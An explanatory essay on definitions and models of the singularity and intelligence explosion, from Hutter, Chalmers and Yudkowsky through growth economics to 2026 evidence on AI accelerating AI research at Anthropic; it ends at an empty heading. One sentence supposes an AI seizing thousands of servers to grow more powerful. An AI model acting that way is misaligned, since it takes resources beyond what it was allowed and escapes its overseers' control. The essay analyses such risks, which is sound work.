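If the computer running a simulated world becomes twice as fast, everything in that world speeds up equally, including the inhabitants' thoughts and clocks, so they notice nothing. If they can see the outside world, it appears to slow down. If the doublings come faster and faster, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, the inhabitants can live through an endless future while only a finite time passes outside, and the world there appears to stop. People outside see the simulated world speed up until they can't follow it, and in the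 extreme case they see only noise. Neither group necessarily sees anyone become more intelligent.

The computer's owners could use extra hardware to add more inhabitants instead. No individual would then think faster or better, though the society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. Hutter doubted that the society would keep getting more intelligent without limit, since decisions don't clearly improve as more individuals take part.

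Chalmers replied that a perfectly uniform speed-up is unlikely. The inhabitants would probably have something slower to compare themselves with, and better algorithms would change how they think as well as how fast. He is probably right about realistic cases, but Hutter's example shows that a threshold for an intelligence explosion can't be based on processing speed alone. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the AI researcher Toby Walsh later revived Vinge's point about the fast-thinking dog, arguing that the dog would still lose to a decent human at chess.

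But the boundary between speed and intelligence is not sharp. Hutter pointed out that if an agent speeds up and its surroundings don't, it has more time to consider each observation and so should make better decisions. Chalmers imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thought it would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs, even if its algorithms were no better than ours.

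Hutter also asked whether intelligence has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses it does, because a player who follows the best strategy can't improve. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it takes far too much computing, so programs can only get closer to it. Suppose perfect play counts as an intelligence I of 1, and a program improves from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999. On this scale its progress has nearly stopped. If we instead measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I), the same program goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and its score can grow without limit. Hutter thought the original scale was more plausible. Because the result depends on the scale, anyone who sets a threshold has to justify their choice of scale.

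In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) measured intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources a system uses. By this measure, a machine that achieves twice as much with twice as many computers is no more intelligent than before. The measure separates better design from more hardware, which suits a definition of the singularity based on self-improving intelligence. But it leaves out part of what Yudkowsky feared, since an AI that took over thousands of servers could become far more powerful without becoming more intelligent in this sense. Muehlhauser and Salamon described an explosion that leads to vastly superhuman AI, which an upper limit on intelligence would not prevent if the limit were far enough above human level.

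### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In 2010 Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, surveyed the many existing equations for accelerating technology. Yudkowsky quotes his conclusion that there was "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Sandberg thought this might be the most important gap and the hardest to fill. A model would seem to require a general understanding of superhuman minds, or at least some limits on their abilities and rates of growth. Moravec's equations, for example, describe computing power and knowledge, but have no term for how good a mind is at designing minds.

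Yudkowsky's 2013 report named the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can invest computing power or better algorithms in thinking and use the results to get a larger, faster or better-designed mind, which can do more thinking. In *New report*, the post announcing the report, he asked whether this process would "die out or blow up".

The argument that the feedback loop dies out comes from computer science. On many problems, equal steps in performance require exponentially more computing, so performance rises only with the logarithm of the work. Suppose an AI does a million units of work. With logarithms to base 10, its return is 6 units. If it reinvests them, it has 1,000,006 units to work with, and its return barely rises, to 6.0000026. In Yudkowsky's version of this future, engineers can build a machine as intelligent as John von Neumann, but millions of these machines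 achieve only logarithmically more than one, because earlier scientists have already made the easier discoveries. Vinge similarly suggested that exponential growth in computing might produce only linear growth in results.

Yudkowsky based the opposite argument on human evolution, which the Institute's website had already cited as a sign that smarter brains had not become harder to evolve. He argued that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step to *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative with a smaller brain. He admitted that this summary was "incredibly oversimplified".

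One difficulty is that the same evidence can support steady or diminishing progress, depending on the scale. Brain volume rose from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus* to 900 in *Homo erectus* and 1,350 in modern humans, and each step took roughly two million years. The two increases are equal in cubic centimetres, but the percentage increase fell from 100 to 50, as in the shrinking series for which Chalmers's argument fails.

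Yudkowsky's own interpretation was more subtle. A larger brain uses more energy, so natural selection favours it only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The announcement describes the growth of these brains as evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful, presumably because its wiring had improved. This avoids the mistake of equating volume with intelligence. But natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving offspring, and a slight advantage in winning allies or mates could greatly increase their number without much improvement in the quality of thought.

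The evidence also comes from an unusual lineage, one that produced intelligent observers. In their commentary on Chalmers's article, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if this almost never happens elsewhere. The absence of a long delay in our own ancestry is likewise weaker evidence than it seems, because a lineage that got stuck would not have produced anyone to observe it. The steps that are difficult for engineers may also differ from those that were difficult for evolution.

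Yudkowsky also insisted that an intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general economic or technological speed-up, so a very high rate of economic growth can't serve as the threshold. His three ranges of loop gain come closer to providing a threshold, but he had no measurements to show which range a real AI would fall into.

To make the question testable, Yudkowsky proposed that his side and Hanson's each write down a curve for the returns on investment and say which historical observations would contradict it. He hoped this would show whether self-improvement is likely to fade or accelerate, but he listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things that people probably couldn't work out.

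## Economic models and tests of the loop, 2015–2026

Growth economists already used curves like those Yudkowsky had asked for, and from 2015 some of them applied their methods to the Singularity. They developed a statistical test for the trend definition and a threshold for the feedback-loop definition.

### Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent a year

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel prize in 2018, asked whether cheap computing would speed up the rest of the economy. He began with the same trend as Kurzweil, calculating that the cost of a standard computation had fallen by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2012. He defined the Singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, a rate at which output doubles in less than four years.

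Cheap computing can't do this alone, because people also need food, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily information can replace them, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1.25 means that when one input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, firms use 1.25 per cent more of it relative to the other. If the elasticity is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on the input that gets cheaper, and the fastest-improving part of the economy eventually dominates it. If the elasticity is below 1, that share shrinks until further improvement has little effect.

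Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25. Growth became extremely rapid after about 70 years. By year 80 wages were rising by 200 per cent a year, although workers' share of output kept falling.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, notes that growth accelerates in this simulation "even though the rate of innovation never changes". The machines improve by 10 per cent a year whether or not they help to design each other. Growth speeds up because better machines produce more output, which the economy invests in more machines. The model therefore has no feedback loop in intelligence, and it tests what should follow from Kurzweil's trend.

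Nordhaus derived seven signs of an approaching Singularity and looked for them in American data:

| Expected sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards the goods whose prices fall fastest | A slight shift away from them, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | An average of 1.3 per cent a year from 1949 to 2014, declining slightly | Negative |
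| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | 1.5 per cent a year in the 1990s, 0.5 per cent from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows rapidly relative to output | A slow fall in every period since 1960 | Negative |
| Information makes up a growing share of capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8 per cent of capital in 1960 to 6.4 per cent in 2012 | Positive |
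| Wage growth rises | 2.0 per cent a year in the 1990s, 1.1 per cent from 2000 to 2013 | Negative |

The two positive results implied that any Singularity was many decades away. In the simulation, growth passed 20 per cent a year when capital received about 80 per cent of income. At the recent rate of increase, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock, and the share held by computers and related equipment had fallen since 1990. Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near", contradicting the title of Kurzweil's book.

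In a revision, Nordhaus (2017) used six tests. Four were negative or ambiguous, and two were weakly positive. The ambiguous one was the most important because it concerned the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. The best estimates were close to 1, and he could not tell whether the true value was above or below 1. He published the final version in a journal in 2021.

He also considered whether official statistics miss the benefits of new technology. Consumer information technology is about 2.5 per cent of the economy, and the 2015 paper assumes that the statistics understate its productivity growth by 10 per cent a year. The paper puts the effect on total productivity growth at 0.025 per cent a year, but 2.5 per cent of 10 per cent is 0.25 per cent. An understatement of 0.25 per cent is noticeable in a growth rate of about 1 per cent, but far too small to hide a Singularity.

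Participants in an online discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, accepted the tests as some evidence against an early date. One objected that the tests rely on a small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about technological change. A more serious limitation is that a feedback loop appears in national statistics only after it has changed the economy. AI inside one company could improve itself for some time before capital's share of income changed. The tests show that cheap computing had not accelerated economic growth by about 2015, but they provide little evidence about a loop that had not yet begun.

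Later growth figures gave Kurzweil little further support. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, American growth has exceeded 3.5 per cent this century only in 2004, when the housing bubble was beginning, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in 2024.

### Growth without limit and infinity at a finite date

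In Nordhaus's simulation, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a "Type I" growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's double exponential is also Type I, while the population curve of 1960 is Type II.

The three economists also classified Kurzweil as Type I and said Vinge appeared to predict Type II. They were probably wrong about Vinge, who had told his critics in 1998 that he did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

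In their models, the type depends on which work machines take over. If machines do all the work of producing goods, output is Y = A·K, where K is the stock of machines and A is the level of technology. If the economy also invests a fixed fraction s of its output, the stock of machines grows at the rate s·A, ignoring wear. Steady technological progress therefore makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially, which is a Type I explosion.

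Now suppose that machines do all the research as well, or instead:

dA/dt = K·A^φ

The exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps with new discoveries. If φ is above zero, the result is Type II. More machines produce more technology, which raises output and pays for more machines, so both growth rates rise fast enough to reach infinity at a finite date.

A Type II explosion can occur even if machines do only part of the work, provided tasks can replace one another fairly easily. In one example, machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and φ is one half. Output then becomes infinite at a finite date if it rises faster than the square root of technology.

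Trammell and Korinek put more weight on production, finding that machines able to build more machines would greatly raise growth even without automated research. Automated research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own.

### The tasks that people still do

Aghion and colleagues thought the natural case is an elasticity of substitution below 1, in which tasks can't easily replace one another. The slowest necessary task then limits the rest.

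Suppose a research project needs 100 equal tasks, all of them essential. If machines take over 90 of them at negligible cost, the same people can concentrate on the other ten and finish ten times as many projects. Making the machines faster adds nothing more. If the tasks can partly replace one another, the limit is higher, reaching a hundredfold when the elasticity of substitution is one half. Growth explodes only if machines take over all 100 tasks.

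Continued automation can still sustain growth. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and the economy settles into steady exponential growth. Capital's share of income levels off at about one third even as machines take over nearly every task, so Nordhaus's test of capital's share would detect very little in such an economy.

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones illustrates weak links with computers. Each of us has 100 million times as many transistors on a desktop computer as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. He thinks it distinctly possible that AI will raise growth above the 2 per cent a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years, but expects weak links to slow the acceleration. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* considers the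 same bottleneck and the fact that growth of 30 per cent a year has never happened. It concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain".

### When research speeds itself up

In 1995 Jones had published an equation that can also describe AI research. Let A be the quality of a technology and R the research effort:

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·R^λ

The exponent λ shows how much extra research effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β shows how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the technology improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

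growth rate of A = c·R^λ/A^β

The growth rate stays constant only if the top of the fraction rises as fast as the bottom. Doubling research effort, R, multiplies the top by 2^λ, and doubling the technology, A, multiplies the bottom by 2^β. One doubling of research effort therefore supports λ/β doublings of the technology. This ratio is the returns to research, r.

Suppose the technology is AI software, and AI does the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. With the number of chips fixed, the growth rate is a constant times A^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. In the general growth equation, p is then 1 + λ − β, so the same condition makes p greater than 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation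 Forethought, uses r to mean p, but both versions of r cross 1 at the same point.

For example, let λ be 1.2 and β be 1, so that r is 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. If the first takes 12 months, the total for infinitely many doublings is

12 + 10.4 + 9.1 + … = 12/(1 − 0.87) ≈ 93 months

using the unrounded ratio. If λ is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The table shows how much difference this makes when β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months:

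| Research effort | Second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, so no feedback | 24 months | 1,023 years |
| Rises with A, r = 0.8 | 13.8 months | 20 years |
| Rises with A, r = 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| Rises with A, r = 1.2 | 10.4 months | 5.8 years |

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity after 179 months instead of 93.

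### Positive feedback when r is below 1

The second row of the table shows positive feedback with r below 1. Better software still speeds up research, and ten doublings take 20 years instead of a thousand. But the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the research effort, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Such a loop amplifies progress that comes from elsewhere. Suppose r is 0.8 and the number of chips doubles every year. The extra chips support 0.8 doublings of software a year, which increase the number of AI researchers and lead to further doublings. The total approaches four software doublings a year, by the same arithmetic as for a loop gain of 0.8, so r has the same role as the gain. If the number of chips stops growing, the loop has nothing left to amplify and progress slows down.

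Progress can take years to slow to its old pace. Suppose AI takes over the research and at first makes progress ten times as fast, so that software efficiency doubles every 1.2 months instead of every 12. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1, progress returns to its old pace only when the software is 100,000 times as efficient, about six years later. At the old pace, six years would have brought a 64-fold improvement. A definition that required r above 1 would exclude this case, although the distinction might not matter to people living through it.

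### Estimates of r for software

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites Epoch AI's finding that each doubling of research input had produced between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency in several areas of AI. It also cites Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's estimate of r for software, which is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Their estimate counts only cognitive work as input and includes improvements other than efficiency. The paper concludes that software research would have about an even chance of accelerating by itself once AI had taken it over.

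This range includes very different futures. With β at 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the second doubling takes 18 months if r is 0.4 and two months if r is 3.6. When r is 3.6, the formula reaches infinity less than 15 months after the start.

The estimates also measure something narrower than Good's idea. If A is efficiency, improving it produces more copies of an AI researcher, but not necessarily a more intelligent one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a "labour explosion". It treats the model as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. That is reasonable, but Sandberg's 2010 complaint still applies, because the equation has no term for how good a mind is at designing minds.

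### Would a shortage of computing power block the loop?

The derivation includes the chips needed to run AI researchers, but not the chips those researchers need for experiments, and better software doesn't produce more chips. In 2025 and 2026, people who study the loop disagreed about whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop it.

The argument that it would is another case of the weak link. If ideas are useless until someone tests them, a million AI researchers sharing enough chips for a thousand would spend most of their time waiting to run tests. Each new researcher would add less than the one before. λ in the equation would fall towards zero, and r would fall with it.

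Past data are hard to interpret because AI companies hired people and bought chips at the same time. Suppose that doubling both cognitive work and experiments doubled efficiency twice, and that each input accounted for one of those doublings. Doubling cognitive work alone would then double efficiency once, which puts r exactly at the threshold. The same correction would turn a range of 0.8 to 3.5 into 0.4 to 1.75. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 already refers to cognitive work alone, so it doesn't need this correction, but it depends on how well they separated the two inputs.

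The main reply is that more efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If an experiment needs half as much computing power, a laboratory can run twice as many. This argument works well for experiments of a fixed size, but less well if some discoveries appear only in the largest models, because companies tend to use efficiency gains to make those models larger.

Davidson and colleagues accept part of the objection. They consider a takeoff within minutes, hours or days very unlikely because computing power is limited and training a leading model takes about three months. AI researchers could avoid this delay for some improvements by changing a finished model, which can take only a day to test. Epoch AI found that selected changes of this kind improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the computing power would. Limited computing power therefore makes the fastest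 scenarios implausible, but whether it would push r below 1 depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Nobody has reliably measured that elasticity for a world with millions of AI researchers.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

AI could also help to relieve the shortage. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, and give rough odds that each would accelerate without help from the others:

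| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training a model, about three months | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and equipment makers | Fitting out factories and making new chips, many months | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work, using robots | Building factories, years | 80% | 10^5 times |

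They expect AI to take over the three kinds of work in this order. They put the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and at 90 per cent for all three loops. These figures leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Robots that build robots start with an r of about 1, because twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, and any improvement in their design raises r further. Past research on chips also had high returns. Doubling all its inputs doubled computing power per dollar about five times, although cognitive work accounts for only part of that gain.

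So the software loop might fail without ending the process. In one of their scenarios, software improves a thousandfold and then stalls until new chips and factories start another acceleration. In another, software and chip technology are too weak to speed up growth until robots expand the whole industry. That would resemble the economy-wide growth Hanson expected in 2008, spread over many countries and companies. An explosion in software alone would be closer to Yudkowsky's single project, and would give most power to whoever owned the chips and the best algorithms.

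Davidson and colleagues set no speed threshold for an intelligence explosion, because they regard any particular cutoff as fairly arbitrary. They would count very fast progress as one even if it never accelerated after AI took over the research.

### The time each round takes

All these loops have delays, but in the equation for dA/dt, every improvement takes effect at once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines what happens when improvements take time. Its example is a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The noise rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone. The equivalent delay in AI research is the time needed to complete one round of improvement, called the generation time.

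If rounds can't become shorter than some minimum, only a finite number of them fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite by then. For example, if A starts at 1 and grows by A² in each round, it goes through 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 and passes three million in the fifth round, but remains finite. Under the corresponding equation without delays, dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite in a finite time.

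Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds shrink quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on meet this condition. If the rounds last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, and no improvement per round is large enough to compensate. When the rounds shrink fast enough, even tiny improvements are sufficient, provided that the sum of the improvements has no limit. An r above 1 is therefore far from enough for a Type II explosion, and growth that accelerates without reaching infinity becomes the normal case.

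In the earlier example with r at 1.2, training time would limit growth almost two years before the physical limit in the table does. By the eleventh doubling, after almost six years, the formula allows only three months per doubling, about the time it now takes to train a model. If a round can't be shorter than that and at best doubles A, growth settles into an exponential with a doubling time of three months. The formula reaches the physical limit, 10^12, after about 40 doublings, 11 days before A becomes infinite.

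The 2026 paper describes a plausible sequence of this kind. Growth is first exponential, at a rate set by the speed of human research. It then accelerates as AI shortens each round, becomes exponential again once the rounds are as short as they can be, and finally levels off.

This makes an explosion hard to recognise from measurements. If monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and continued in that pattern, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, although the early figures look like an approach to infinity. Kurzweil mistook this type of curve for a double exponential in 2001. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, so a measured r above 1 is evidence of acceleration over the range measured but does not prove what comes later.

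Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a system's reliability rises from 99 to 100 per cent, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, although it makes only slightly fewer mistakes. A finite speed-up can still be dangerous. If AI makes research ten times as fast and the speed then stays constant, each year brings a decade of progress. The paper suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

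## What each definition says about AI in 2025 and 2026

Executives at AI companies announced that the process had begun, but no outside group examined a company's own records of it until more than a year later. The executives used words from all three definitions, so the evidence they gave is a better guide to what they meant than their wording.

### Public claims that it has begun

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. The event horizon is a metaphor for unpredictability, but his evidence concerned the feedback loop. Scientists were telling OpenAI that AI had made them two or three times as productive, and researchers could use AI to do AI research faster. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and acknowledged that it differs from a system that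 updates its own code without help. Fortune (2025) likewise paraphrased his event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

Altman found the approach of superintelligence "much less weird" than it might seem, and described how wonders become routine and then become the minimum everyone expects. If people get used to each step, the future is closer to Kurzweil's smooth curve than to what Vinge described.

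In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, called in September for AI companies to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, and attributed this to the models' growing ability to help build their successors. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quotes a passage in which he said that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This is a fairly modest claim about the feedback loop. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", which he evidently thinks has not happened yet.

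The difference between full and partial matters because people now use "recursive self-improvement" almost as loosely as "Singularity". The programmer Simon Willison uses it for AI systems that help to train their successors (Willison, 2026, lists posts on the subject). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Neither meaning includes Yudkowsky's condition that each improvement leads to enough further ones. A team of people with good coding assistants satisfies Willison's meaning, and a machine that designed one successor unaided would satisfy Anthropic's even if the loop stopped there.

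Google's co-founder Sergey Brin seems to have meant something like Willison's version. According to *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, he said in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models.

Bauschard (2026) made the boldest claim at the end of November, in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*. He described the Singularity as machines that outthink people, start improving themselves and set off an intelligence explosion. But most of his evidence is a list of what people achieved with AI in one week, including claimed proofs of famous conjectures. These achievements are signs of what the models can do, and a very capable model need not be improving itself.

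### A steeper trend

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, so that people can compare models released years apart. Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress on the index therefore sped up once and has been roughly steady since.

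METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024. METR's table of January 2026 gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, while the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated about four months. In one year, task length grows 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months, eightfold if it doubles every four months, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models had reached that length by the spring of 2026, so the series can't show whether the doubling time has shortened again.

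A steeper curve of this kind is not a Singularity by Kurzweil's definition. He calculated the 2045 date by comparing the price of computing with the capacity of human brains, not from test scores or task lengths. An exponential also has no special point, however steep it is, and a steeper one only reaches a given level sooner. Kurzweil can fairly say that he expected progress to speed up, but in his formula computing speeds up gradually and continuously, whereas the growth rate of Epoch's index nearly doubled around one date and then stayed at the new rate.

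His other threshold, when unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress, might arrive well before 2045. A test score can't show that either, because it measures what the models can do, not whether people can keep up with them.

A total can also grow at an accelerating rate while each part grows at a steady rate, if the faster-growing parts become a larger share of it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising.

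Suppose, for example, that one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their total goes from 10 to 41.5, then 210 and then 1,386. It grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though each company grows at a constant rate. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it made up most of the total, which would be a real acceleration for the industry.

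### Why a share of the work is not a loop gain

Evidence about the feedback loop has to come from inside the companies, and Anthropic has published more of it than most. It reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make these ratings, and "led" covers work that people still supervised.

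We can infer little about the loop's speed from such shares. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, a 100-day project would take 74 days, which is about 1.35 times as fast. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because nobody knows how long Claude's share would have taken people, or how much Claude speeds up the rest. If people also did the other 74 per cent one and a half times as fast, the project would take about 49 days, roughly doubling the overall speed.

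The share of code is even harder to interpret. Programmers may ask for more code when getting it takes almost no effort, and writing code is only one part of research.

Estimates of individual productivity also don't show how much AI speeds up a company. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double their estimate from a few months earlier with an older model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. If a twelvefold speed-up applied to 55 per cent of the work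 and nothing else changed, the company would work only about twice as fast.

None of these numbers measures loop gain, the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. A laboratory could work 1.35 or 12 times as fast while each discovery still made the next one harder.

Forecasts based on the shares are fragile too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and has nearly automated it by the end of that year. With only the figures for February and August, almost any date is possible. If the share rises by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100 per cent in early 2028. If it multiplies by 26 every six months, as it did between February and August if the February figure was 1 per cent, the date is November 2026.

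### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on staffing, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the most direct outside evidence so far on whether AI speeds up AI research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

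As thezvi points out, someone who plots only Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. The company's unreleased internal models make that account much harder to defend. Outsiders who rely on published scores, such as Epoch's, will therefore notice an acceleration late.

The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are treated, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

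A low starting rate alone could produce most of the difference. If, to use invented numbers, Anthropic's models had improved by 10 points a year while it was catching up and the industry's by 14, then an Anthropic rate of 19 points a year now would be 1.9 times its own earlier rate and about 1.4 times the industry's. METR listed an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration, along with the index's emphasis on tasks that are easy to check. However, some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model is in practice.

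METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If that guess is right and growth is 1.9 times the old rate, AI contributes about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

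Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public version and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the removals leave outsiders unable to check the 80 per cent, the figure that matters most for the feedback-loop definition.

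### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes something like the threshold that the feedback-loop definition lacks. The company reaches it when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic first said that it had not reached the threshold, and within about three months said that it had.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic called it plausible that the overall speedup factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but says those models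 might already have crossed the threshold.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows the change through the documents that Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. With the system cards, the technical reports that the company publishes with its models, they give this sequence:

| 2026 | Document | Position on a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
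| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling attributable to AI; a speed-up of at least 1.5 |
| Autumn | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | A speed-up of 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |
| Before 10 November | First amended prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
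| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Anthropic has met it, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But if a company can meet a threshold by expecting to reach it, the threshold is partly a forecast. Anthropic observed that AI was speeding up its research and relied on that trend to say that the doubling had come.

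The word "attributable" also matters when the figures are so close to 2. If a company progresses 1.9 times as fast and 80 per cent of the gain is due to AI, AI alone has raised its pace to only about 1.7 times the original. Since METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3, no one could say with much confidence whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold in November.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

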